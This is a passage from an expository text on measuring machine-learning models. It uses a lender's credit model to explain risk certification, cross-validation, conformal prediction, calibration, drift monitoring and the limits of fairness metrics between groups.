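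A lender that assesses written applications could measure the influence of larger units of text, for instance by swapping the whole passage about employment between applicants and counting how many decisions change. Such a passage has a clear meaning and contains most of the text that repeats the same information, though some swaps would produce applications that contradict themselves.

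## What can be said about accuracy

Accuracy is easier to measure than the influence of inputs because it takes only a model's predictions and the outcomes. The lender knows that f₁ misclassified 240 of 2,000 held-out loans, or 12%. How much the lender can conclude from this error rate depends on whether the question is about f₁ or the models that will replace it, and on whether future applicants resemble past borrowers.

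### Today's model and the models to come

Model risk is the expected loss of one fitted model on a new case:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

Here f stays fixed, and the average runs over new applicants X and their outcomes Y. Algorithm risk is the average of the model risk over the models that A would produce from fresh datasets of n loans:

Rₙ(A) = E[ R(fₙ) ], where fₙ = A(Dₙ, s).

This average also runs over datasets and seeds. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates.

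An operator that retrains needs to know both the risk of its current model, R(f₁), and the risk of its training algorithm, Rₙ(A). Suppose A returns a model with a 10% error rate nine times out of ten and a model with a 30% error rate otherwise. The algorithm risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, although neither model has that error rate. Only R(f₁) matters to someone whom f₁ has refused. A regulator deciding whether the lender may keep retraining without fresh approval needs Rₙ(A), and would also want to know about the occasional bad model.

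The same algorithm can produce both useful and useless models. Platte and colleagues trained one design of their underground location model 77 times on the same data. The model learned something useful in 43 runs and predicted the same location every time in the other 34. The average was still so far above chance that the design would have passed a test of its average. They recommend judging a design by the level that 95% of its runs exceed. With 59 runs, the worst result is a safe lower estimate of that level, because the chance that all 59 exceed the level is only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Since their runs shared one dataset, this measures the randomness of training but not the variation that new data would add.

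### How many loans a guarantee takes

Suppose a regulator wants proof that the error rate is below 10%, and accepts a 5% chance of certifying something that fails this standard. A model with an error rate of exactly 10% has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, of making no mistakes on 29 held-out loans. The lender can therefore certify one fitted model with 29 held-out loans if the model gets them all right. On 2,000 held-out loans, a model could make up to 177 mistakes and still pass. f₁ made 240 mistakes, so it fails, though the lender could certify that its error rate is below 14%.

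Certifying the algorithm takes far more data, because each independent trial of A needs its own training set. In a simple test that Luo and Barber describe, the lender would divide its records into batches of 10,001 loans, train a new model on 10,000 loans from each batch and test it on the one left over. Every batch gives one prediction, which is wrong with probability Rₙ(A). The lender would again need 29 correct predictions in a row, which would take 29 batches, or about 290,000 loans, and it has only 12,000.

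Even 290,000 loans would often be too few, because an algorithm with a true risk of 5% would get through 29 batches without a mistake only 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of certifying it, the lender would need about 180 batches, or 1.8 million loans. For the same chance of certifying a fitted model with the same error rate, the lender would need about 180 held-out loans.

Using only one loan per batch for testing looks wasteful, but Luo and Barber proved that no black-box test can do much better. Let α be the accepted probability of a wrong certificate, τ the error threshold, N the number of loans available and Rₘₐₓ the highest error rate that any model could have in this population. If A has a risk below τ, a valid test certifies it with a probability of at most about

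α × ( (Rₘₐₓ − Rₙ(A)) / (Rₘₐₓ − τ) )^(N/n).

If A never made a mistake and Rₘₐₓ were 1, the lender's limit would be 5.7%, the same as the limit for certifying a perfectly stable algorithm. The lender has enough loans for only one batch of the simple test, which reaches 5.6%.

Like the proof for stability, this one uses a near-copy of A that differs from A only when the training set contains one rare income, but in this proof the near-copy returns a model that is almost always wrong in that case.

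Two further results rule out ways to avoid the limit. When the loss has no upper bound, as with the money lost on a loan of any size, a valid test has at most probability α of certifying an algorithm, however many loans the lender has. A similar limit applies to comparing algorithms. If the lender's network beats a decision tree on the held-out loans, the lender learns which of the two fitted models is better, but much less about which method will do better next quarter.

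As with stability, the lender could test A at a smaller training size, using 29 batches of 401 loans. But models trained on 400 loans are probably less accurate.

Algorithmic stability might seem to solve the problem, since a stable algorithm should return similar models from similar data. Luo and Barber show that it helps only in an extreme case. For an algorithm that uses no random numbers and has stability β, measured by the loss,

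E| R(fₙ) − Rₙ(A) | ≤ 2nβ.

With 10,000 training loans, β would have to be at most 0.0000005 for this bound to keep the two risks within one percentage point of each other on average. Testing f₁ would then be nearly the same as testing A, because all the fitted models would be about equally accurate. If the lender can assume only that β is at most 0.0002, the limit stays at 5.7%. An algorithm can have an average change as small as 0.0002 from removing a loan and still occasionally return a terrible model.

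For a lender with 12,000 loans, the realistic course is to test every new model before it replaces the old one.

### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation uses the available data more fully than a single held-out set. The lender would divide its 12,000 loans into ten groups of 1,200, train a model on nine groups, test it on the tenth, and rotate until each group had been the test set once. The result is the average of the ten error rates, which analysts often take as the error rate of the model they then train on all 12,000 loans.

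*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proved that, in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates algorithm risk better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted. The true error of a least-squares model depends on its coefficients, while the cross-validation result depends only on the residuals. With normally distributed noise, the coefficients and residuals are independent given the inputs. An analyst would therefore learn just as much about their own model by cross-validating someone else's dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes. The distinction matters less when there are far more cases than variables, because the fitted models then differ little.

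The usual confidence intervals can also be much too narrow. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The standard formula treats the individual errors as independent, but they are not, because each case helps train the models tested on the other cases. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the procedure inside subsets of the data to see how much its result varies, brought the miss rate close to 10% in many of their examples.

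The lender can reduce the part of the variation that comes from randomly dividing the loans into groups. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) showed in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that this noise arises mainly when some cases are tested more often than others. Ordinary cross-validation largely avoids it by testing each case equally often, whereas repeated random splits do not. No choice of splits removes the uncertainty from having only one sample of loans.

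Cross-validation is a black-box procedure, so the 5.7% limit applies to any certificate based on it. Cross-validation may estimate the algorithm risk well, but the lender cannot prove this without assumptions about A or the population.

A related problem arises when the lender tests f₁ on 2,000 held-out loans and then retrains on all 12,000, because nobody has tested the model that is then used. Bates and colleagues consider this minor in linear regression, where it makes the intervals only slightly too narrow. It could be serious with a training procedure that sometimes collapses.

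### A guarantee for any algorithm

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on how good A is. Instead of a single prediction, it returns a set of possible outcomes, large enough to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. For a rate of 90%, the lender would proceed as follows:

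1. It trains f₁ as usual and sets aside 1,000 of the held-out loans for calibration.
2. For each calibration loan, it subtracts from 1 the probability that f₁ gave to the outcome that actually occurred. A large result means that the outcome was a surprise.
3. It sorts the 1,000 results in increasing order and takes the 901st as a cutoff q. The position is 0.9 × 1,001, rounded up.
4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome whose result would be at most q.

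If q is 0.70, the set contains every outcome that f₁ gives a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a default probability of 0.23 gets the set "repay". An applicant with a default probability of 0.40 gets "repay or default", so the model cannot narrow that case to one outcome at the chosen rate.

The proof assumes that the new applicant and the 1,000 calibration borrowers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,001 cases is equally probable. The applicant's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so the probability that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%.

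This argument doesn't depend on the network, so the lender can repeat the procedure for f₂ with new calibration loans and make the same claim. The guarantee still holds for a bad model, but the prediction sets are larger. If f₁ were useless, most applicants would get "repay or default". The lender should therefore also report how many applicants get a single predicted outcome.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over applicants. With 1,000 calibration loans, the rate the lender achieves this quarter varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the lender aims for 91.5%, it can be about 95% confident of achieving at least 90%. This stronger statement assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, not merely exchangeable.

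The rate is also an average over people, which matters more for a single applicant. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of employees and 70% of self-employed applicants. If one applicant in five is self-employed, the overall rate is 90%, and the guarantee holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that many applications need validity for the given individual, which an average does not provide.

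The lender can guarantee 90% for each of several groups by calculating a separate cutoff for each. Each group needs at least nine calibration loans, because with fewer the prediction set must include every outcome. It needs many more for the rate to be reliable in any one quarter. The lender cannot extend a useful guarantee to each individual, because no past borrower has exactly the same data as the new applicant. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs such as income vary continuously, a method with a 90% guarantee for each person in every possible population must include each outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the applicant's data. The lender could meet that standard without any data by answering "repay or default" for a random nine out of ten applicants.

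The exchangeability assumption is hard for a lender to meet because the calibration borrowers took out their loans earlier, perhaps in a better economy, and the lender had accepted all of them.

### Where the errors fall

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of cases. In *Beyond Average Performance*, Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021) report a classifier's errors by region of the input space. Their methods work with any classifier and don't require access to its internals. The simpler method divides the range of one input into intervals and counts each type of mistake in each interval. Another searches for combinations of conditions, such as low income and a new job, under which the errors differ markedly from the overall pattern.

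The simpler method has been demonstrated on 675 breast tumours, where a basic classifier made 16 mistakes, an error rate of 2.4%. One of the inputs rates the cell nuclei on a scale from 1 to 10. For ratings of 5 to 7, the model was wrong in 6 of 57 cases, or 10.5%. For a rating of 1, its error rate was among the lowest, with only 4 mistakes in 426 cases. But three of these were malignant tumours that it had called benign, the most dangerous kind of error, and it made this error at no other rating. Three cases are too few for firm conclusions, but they would give a doctor a reason to double-check benign results for tumours with a rating of 1.

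Torgo and colleagues obtain their predictions by cross-validation, so the pattern describes models that the algorithm tends to produce. To find the weak regions of f₁, the lender would have to use its held-out loans, and its error estimates for small regions would be imprecise. If f₁ made 6 mistakes on 50 loans, its true error rate in that region could be from about 5% to 24%. Testing 100 regions at the 5% level would also flag about five even if the model were equally accurate everywhere. The lender should confirm any weak region on loans not used in the search.

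### Scores as probabilities

Counting wrong decisions ignores how far each score was from the truth. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the borrowers with a score of 0.20 default. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank borrowers, which analysts commonly measure by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Halving every score of a calibrated model would leave the AUC the same, but the scores would then be half the observed default rates.

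A standard check fits the equation

log-odds of default = a + b × log-odds of the score,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Perfect calibration requires an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If b is 1 and a is positive, every score is too low. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme: the differences in risk between borrowers are smaller than the scores suggest.

This check is useful at the meta level because the lender can repeat it for each new model and correct a wrong intercept without retraining. But calibration alone does not make a model informative. If 15% of borrowers default, a model that scores everyone 0.15 is calibrated but cannot distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones.

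### When the population changes

All these measurements describe the population from which the test cases came. Distribution shift can make a reported accuracy wrong even if the model does not change. Suppose f₁ misclassifies 8% of employees and 28% of self-employed borrowers. If one borrower in five is self-employed, its error rate is 12%. If their share doubles, the rate rises to 16%, although f₁ is as accurate as before on each group.

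Researchers call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not. The lender can predict its effect by reweighting the held-out loans to match the new mix. If the observed error rate is 20%, the new mix explains four of the eight additional percentage points, and the lender has to look for another cause of the other four. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a similar order for reviewing credit models, testing first for changes in the composition of the portfolio, then for covariate shift, and attributing only the remaining deterioration to the model.

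Some decline in accuracy is normal. In *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, all the models lost accuracy over time unless the researchers updated them. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports somewhat lower AUCs on later loans for all three models, though their ranking stayed the same.

The AUC can also stay steady while the predicted probabilities become badly inaccurate. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans made through LendingClub in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, and models trained on the 2016 loans did little better. However, the 2013 models' predicted probabilities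 no longer matched the defaults. Adding the same constant to all the log-odds largely removed the mismatch.

A shift of this size matters to a lender with a fixed threshold. If the odds of default rose by the same factor for everyone, borrowers with a score of 0.20 would default about 29% of the time. The lender would be accepting people whom its policy excludes, and could not tell this from the AUC. Shoeibi and colleagues do not claim that the relationship between inputs and defaults stayed the same. When they artificially altered outcomes to test their audit, it detected only the larger changes.

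### Monitoring a model in use

A lender that tests its model every month at the 5% level will eventually get a false alarm. Over three years, the probability is about 84% if the months are independent and nothing has changed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on an earlier rule by Podkopaev and Ramdas that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The rule raises an alarm at time t if

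Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance.

U₀ is an upper confidence limit for the error rate before deployment, and Lₜ is a lower limit for the average error rate since then. Lₜ has to hold at all times simultaneously so that the lender can check it as often as it likes.

This protection makes the rule slow to raise an alarm. With 12% errors on 2,000 held-out loans, one standard formula gives a U₀ of about 15%. If the lender tolerates an increase of two points, Lₜ must exceed 17% before the rule raises an alarm. The running average adds further delay. If the error rate is 12% for two years and then doubles to 24%, the average after another year is only 16%, and the rule will probably still not have raised an alarm.

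Lenders also have to wait for outcomes, since a three-year loan may take three years to count as repaid. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of known outcomes that monitoring requires. They use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, and use the few known ones to correct its bias. Suppose the first model's error rate on 5,000 open loans is 10% when calculated from predicted outcomes. On 200 finished loans, it is 9% when calculated from predicted outcomes but 13% when calculated from actual ones. The corrected estimate for the open loans is 10% + (13% − 9%) = 14%.

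The method needs no assumption about the quality of the guesses, but the finished loans must be a random sample of all loans. Loans that end within a few months are not a random sample, because they include the early defaults but none of the loans still being paid on schedule.

After an alarm, it is still necessary to find out what has changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates a change in the level of risk from a change in the relationship between scores and outcomes. Xu studied models that predict which homeowners will pay off their mortgage early, often by refinancing when interest rates fall. Many more homeowners do this when rates fall, but the scores may still correctly identify who is most likely to. Xu's method therefore takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and examines only which loans were repaid. In the calibration equation, this removes the intercept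 a and leaves the slope b.

Xu applied the method to 1.3 million American mortgages from 1999 to 2025, comparing a frozen model with one retrained each January on the previous ten years. According to Xu's level monitor, the level of early repayment from 2016 on was outside the tolerated range in 69 of 116 months for the retrained model and 70 for the frozen one, so yearly retraining hardly reduced these alarms. The models differed more in slope. One of Xu's tests detected a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018 and a rise in the retrained model's in August 2019, although neither slope fell far enough to trigger the main alarm.

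The study also shows that the AUC is a poor basis for alarms. Xu simulated months using the actual loans and number of early repayments but a fixed slope. For the retrained model, these simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% from 2016 on (48% to 100%). These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the monthly variation in AUC could have occurred without any change in the relationship that the model had learned.

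### Nearly three years underground

Platte and colleagues retested unchanged models and showed how much a conventional accuracy figure can overstate performance in use. For each location, they measured precision, the share of predictions of that location that were correct, and then averaged it over all locations. Across 112 model designs, the median was 0.992 when the test recordings were randomly selected from the same walks as the training recordings. It fell to 0.797 for a phone that had not contributed training data, and to 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was also new.

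The first figure was so high partly because the models worked on overlapping windows of up to 14 seconds, and two consecutive windows could share 99.86% of their measurements. A random split therefore put near-copies of the test cases into the training set. The lender would make a milder version of this mistake if the same borrower had one loan in the training data and another in the test data.

After 34 months, the type of input that held up best gave a median precision of 0.422 on the 42 locations that were still accessible, compared with 0.024 for guessing. About 18% of the same models' predictions were for places that nobody could reach any more.

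Across all 95 original locations, precision fell from 0.656 to 0.187, or by 47 percentage points. The closed locations account for 23.5 of these points. Up to 21.4 more may be due to uncertain boundaries between locations, because the researchers had to reconstruct where the old markers had been. The remaining 2 to 23 points are due to real change in the magnetic signal and any effect of the newer phone. An operator that reported only the total drop would have greatly overstated how much the signal had changed.

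The random split was also a poor guide to which design to choose. Excluding designs with an input that never worked, a design's rank on the random split had practically no correlation with its rank with a new phone or a new person. The ranks with a new phone and with a new person were closely correlated (0.82). The lender would do better to compare network designs on loans from a later period than the training data.

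## What can be said about residual bias

The lender's spring model f₁ misclassified 240 of the 2,000 held-out loans. Suppose that 500 of the borrowers were young and 1,500 were old, and that the model made 120 mistakes in each group. The error rate is then 24% for young borrowers and 8% for old ones, so neither group's rate is close to the overall 12%.

"Bias" has two meanings here. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, as when every borrower's score is two percentage points too high. In discussions of discrimination, bias usually means a difference between groups, and residual bias is of this kind. For example, if scores are three points too high for the young and one point too low for the old, the errors cancel out across all 2,000 borrowers, but young applicants still lose loans because of them.

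### Comparing two groups

f₁ flags a borrower as a likely defaulter when the score exceeds 0.20. The table shows one way the 240 mistakes could arise.

| | Young borrowers | Old borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 1,500 |
| Defaulted | 150 | 150 |
| Defaulted and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Repaid but flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
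| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that would get the loan. The false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model flags, here 60 of 350 young borrowers and 60 of 1,350 old borrowers. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters the model misses, and precision is the share of flagged borrowers who default.

Calibration within groups requires each score to match the default rate in every group. Of the borrowers who score 0.30, for example, 30% of the young and 30% of the old should default. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants, Chouldechova (2017) notes that calibrated scores can still have unequal precision between groups at a given threshold. This happens if, for example, most flagged young borrowers score about 0.50 and most flagged old ones about 0.25.

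f₁ has the same precision and misses the same share of defaults in both groups, but a reliable young borrower is almost four times as likely as a reliable old one to be denied a loan because of a false positive.

### Why some difference has to remain

Chouldechova showed that this pattern follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who default. Of N borrowers, Np default, and the model catches Np(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the precision, the model wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV reliable borrowers for every defaulter it catches. Dividing by the N(1 − p) reliable borrowers gives the false positive rate:

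FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The base rate is 30% for the young and 10% for the old. With precision and detection rate both at 0.6 in each group, the false positive rate has to be 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 17.1% for the young and 1/9 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 4.4% for the old.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates only by making precision or the detection rate unequal. It could flag more old borrowers until their false positive rate also reached 17.1%, but at the same detection rate, only 28% of the flagged old borrowers would be defaulters. It could instead lower the false positive rate for the young to 4.4% at the same precision, but it would then catch only 16% of young defaulters. More accurate predictions would shrink the gap without removing it. If precision and detection were both 0.9, the false positive rates would be 4.3% for the young and 1.1% for the old.

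This arithmetic explains a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Both were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal detection rates, these base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a higher detection rate for Black defendants.

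Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for reliable borrowers in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

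The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of defaulters and x that of reliable borrowers, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

py + (1 − p)x = p, or x = p(1 + x − y).

This has to hold for two different values of p, which is possible only if 1 + x − y is zero. Then x is 0 and y is 1, so every defaulter scores 1 and every reliable borrower scores 0. Scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These limits apply to human judges and loan officers as much as to neural networks.

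These results do not justify every gap. They do not show which measure should take priority, and they take the recorded base rates as given, even though records of reoffending, for instance, depend partly on whom the police arrest.

### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Keeping ethnicity out of the data, as is done for f₁, may not remove a gap between ethnic groups, because postcode can act as a proxy. Suppose the applicants belong to two equally large ethnic groups, A and B. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and 20% in the south, and in group B the shares are reversed. If the lender refuses 40% of northern applicants and 10% of southern ones, it refuses 34% of group A and 16% of group B.

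Removing the postcode as well helps only if the other inputs do not contain the same information. The lender can check this by training a second model to predict ethnicity from income, debts, employment and missed payments. If that model does much better than chance, the credit model could use the same pattern.

Deleting a trait can even create a gap. Three months in the current job may be a warning sign in a 50-year-old but normal for a 22-year-old. A model without access to age has to treat both the same way, so it may overestimate the risk of young applicants.

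Variable importance is poor evidence that a model is free of such effects. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, describes experiments in which researchers deliberately built discriminatory models whose SHAP explanations looked harmless. It concludes that explanations produced after training cannot certify fairness. It also describes the opposite problem, in which a model passes every test of outcomes but weighs debt more heavily against one group than another.

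Bias can also enter through the outcome that the model learns to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes how a British medical school in the 1980s trained a program on its past admission decisions. The program learned to disadvantage women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors had. An employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late could disadvantage poorer people who live far from the city centre, even if it records lateness perfectly.

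### The loans that the lender never made

The lender trains on repayments instead of its staff's past decisions, so it avoids the medical school's mistake. But it knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, a problem known as selective labels. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that a correction based on such records can leave a gap among all applicants, and that this gap can harm the same group that the earlier decisions harmed.

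Suppose there are 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each age group, half with strong credit histories and half with weak ones. A new model would approve 90% of those with strong histories and 50% of those with weak ones, whatever their age, so it would approve 70% of creditworthy applicants in each group.

But in the past, the lender approved all of these old applicants and only one in five of the young ones with weak histories. Its records contain 500 creditworthy young borrowers with strong histories and 100 with weak ones, and the model approves 500 of these 600, or 83%. The lender wrongly concludes that the model favours the young, and makes approval harder for them. If the model now approves 80% of the young with strong histories and 20% of those with weak ones, the approval rate in the records falls to 420 of 600, or 70%, and the groups appear equal. Among all creditworthy young applicants,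 the approval rate is now only 50%.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar effect in data on police stops in New York. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the police records. They estimated that in the city's population the rate would still be 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people whom the police stopped were similar in all other recorded respects to those they did not stop, which may well be false.

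The remedy is to weight each recorded case by one divided by its chance of entering the records. In the loan example, each young borrower with a weak history counts five times. The corrected model's approval rate for the young is then (400 + 5 × 20)/1,000 = 50%, which reveals the gap.

To calculate these weights, the lender needs the files of refused applicants, and its past decisions must have depended only on recorded information. If loan officers also relied on their impressions from interviews, the weights will be wrong. Weighting also cannot help with a type of applicant the lender never approved.

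Retraining tends to correct scores that are too low and preserve scores that are too high, because once f₁ is in use, new training data include outcomes only for the applicants the lender approved. Suppose f₁ gives young self-employed applicants a score of 0.25 when only 12% of them would default. The lender refuses them all, so it records no outcomes that would reveal the error. As older loans drop out of the data each quarter, later models are trained on less and less evidence about such applicants. If f₁ had instead underestimated their risk, the lender would have approved them, recorded the defaults and corrected the error at the next retraining.

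In policing, the distortion comes from extra records instead of missing ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime level. If the police patrol it more heavily, they record more crime there than elsewhere, and the figures appear to justify the patrols.

A lender can limit this feedback by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, though this leads to some additional defaults. If it approves one in 50 of those who score between 0.20 and 0.30, it can give each of these loans a weight of 50.

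### How much the gaps vary between models

Even with complete records, the gap between groups may change whenever the lender trains a new model. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times on the same census data to predict who earns over $50,000. The average of two gaps between men and women, in false positive rates and in detection rates, varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less.

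The main cause was the order of the training examples, which training reshuffles on every pass through the data. When runs shared the same order but had different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell together from one pass to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared starting weights but not the order, the correlation was 0.04. High-earning women were the smallest category in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during late training was almost twice that of any other category.

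Someone could abuse this sensitivity. Ganesh and colleagues took fully trained models and trained them for one more pass over the data, in a chosen order. One order reduced the gap about as much as established methods for removing bias, and another widened it while largely preserving overall accuracy.

Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable, because software may use different low-level operations from run to run, and rounding errors depend on the order of additions. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, a 2021 study of 22 bias-reduction techniques and five baselines, reports that fairness measures varied by up to 12.6% between supposedly identical runs. One technique lowered a measure of bias from 7.8% to 6.1% in a single comparison, but raised the average over 16 runs from 7.4% to 8.7%.

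*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a comparison by Friedler and colleagues, who found that the results of bias-reduction methods were also sensitive to how the data were split into training and test sets.

The problem persists in recent, larger models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech recognition model that differ only in their seed. For Black speakers, for whom the model performed worst, the spread across the six versions was 2.7 times as wide as the confidence interval an analyst would have calculated from a single version.

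Not every system varies like this. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a correction applied to the outputs of a vendor's early warning system. The results by gender and residency did not change across 20 seeds, because the correction used the group sizes in the dataset to choose which group to help. A stable gap can still be large. The false positive rate was 77.3% for international students and 43.8% for domestic students with every seed.

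### Arbitrary decisions and small average gaps

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue that researchers should study the whole range of models that a learning algorithm could produce. They drew 101 random samples with replacement from each training set, trained a model on each and repeated this for 10 divisions of the data. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, it is

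1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

If 70 of 101 models would approve an applicant and 31 would refuse, self-consistency is 0.57, close to the minimum of about 0.5. About half of the defendants in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7 with random forests, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was effectively random.

Averaged over many models, the differences between groups were mostly small. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the average false positive rates were 14.7% for non-white and 12.6% for white defendants. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard datasets are close to fair before anyone applies a correction, and that earlier studies often reported larger gaps because they examined only a few models.

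Cooper and colleagues give strong evidence that individual decisions can be arbitrary, but their conclusion about fairness concerns an average over models, while an applicant faces only one. If half of the models had a 10-point gap against the young and the other half a 10-point gap against the old, the average gap would be zero even though every model had a large one. They acknowledge that there may be no single model that achieves the average result, and that their individual models had radically different error rates by group.

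One proposed method combines the models and makes no prediction when self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75. The fairness figures for this method leave out everyone without a prediction, which for random forests on the COMPAS data would be almost half of the defendants. Somebody still has to decide those cases, perhaps with a bias of their own. The method also does not always close the gap in error rates between groups. On an older census dataset, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell only from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points, and the method withheld predictions for men more often than for women.

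A model with small gaps in error rates can still be biased in other ways. By Chouldechova's identity, groups with equal error rates but different base rates must have unequal precision. If the records cover only past approvals, the gap in error rates may be small in the records but large among applicants.

### What one audit can establish

An audit of f₁ should give a confidence interval for each gap. The false positive rates of 17.1% and 4.4% differ by 12.7 percentage points. They come from 350 and 1,350 reliable borrowers, so the standard error of the difference is

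√(0.171 × 0.829/350 + 0.044 × 0.956/1,350) ≈ 0.021,

and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 17 points. If the tolerance is 5 points, f₁ clearly fails. If it is 10, the lender needs more data before it can say whether f₁ passes.

This interval accounts only for the chance in which borrowers were in the test. To forecast the gap of the summer model f₂, the lender must also account for variation between models. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across retrainings, a figure that a lender with only one audited model would not know. This variation applies to both f₁ and f₂, so the standard deviation of the forecast is √(2.1² + 3² + 3²), or 4.7 points. The 95% range for the gap of f₂ is then about 3 to 22 points, even if the population stays the same.

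Ganesh and colleagues offer a way to estimate how the gap varies across training runs using only one run. They measured the gap after each of that run's last 200 passes through the training data and found nearly the same distribution as across separate runs. They kept the training data fixed, however, so the method does not measure the effect of new loans.

Over longer periods, the population changes as well. *Emerging algorithmic bias* follows models that predict complications after surgery in American veterans' hospitals, using 1.74 million cases. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups drifted in both the original models and regularly updated ones. Updating a model after a gap had widened sometimes returned the gap to its earlier level and sometimes widened it further. *Open questions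 and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls such changes in the gaps "fairness drift" and asks when they should lead a hospital to pause a tool.

The lender therefore has to audit f₂ before using it, even if f₁ passed and f₂ is more accurate overall. It should also run the audit on the exact system that will make the decisions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept trained models fixed and changed how computers ran them, for instance by storing numbers with fewer digits to save memory. When a language model predicted who is employed, one such change made it select 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which brought the model under a 5-point limit it had previously exceeded.

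Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the format that uses fewer computing resources is fairer, because the model failed again when they made it select the original number of people. Their results also show the value of confidence intervals. In their main comparisons of such formats, 8 of the 22 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark changed, and none of the other 58 did. They recommend that auditors fix the groups, tests and computing set-up before seeing any scores, and report how far each verdict depends on the set-up separately from its sampling error.

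In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose that differences in error rates between groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. They also propose that operators could publish error rates even for models that nobody can interpret.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If many models are equally accurate but have different gaps, the lender can train several and choose the one with the smallest gap. Under US law, a firm can be liable for refusing an alternative that serves its business equally well and disadvantages a protected group less.

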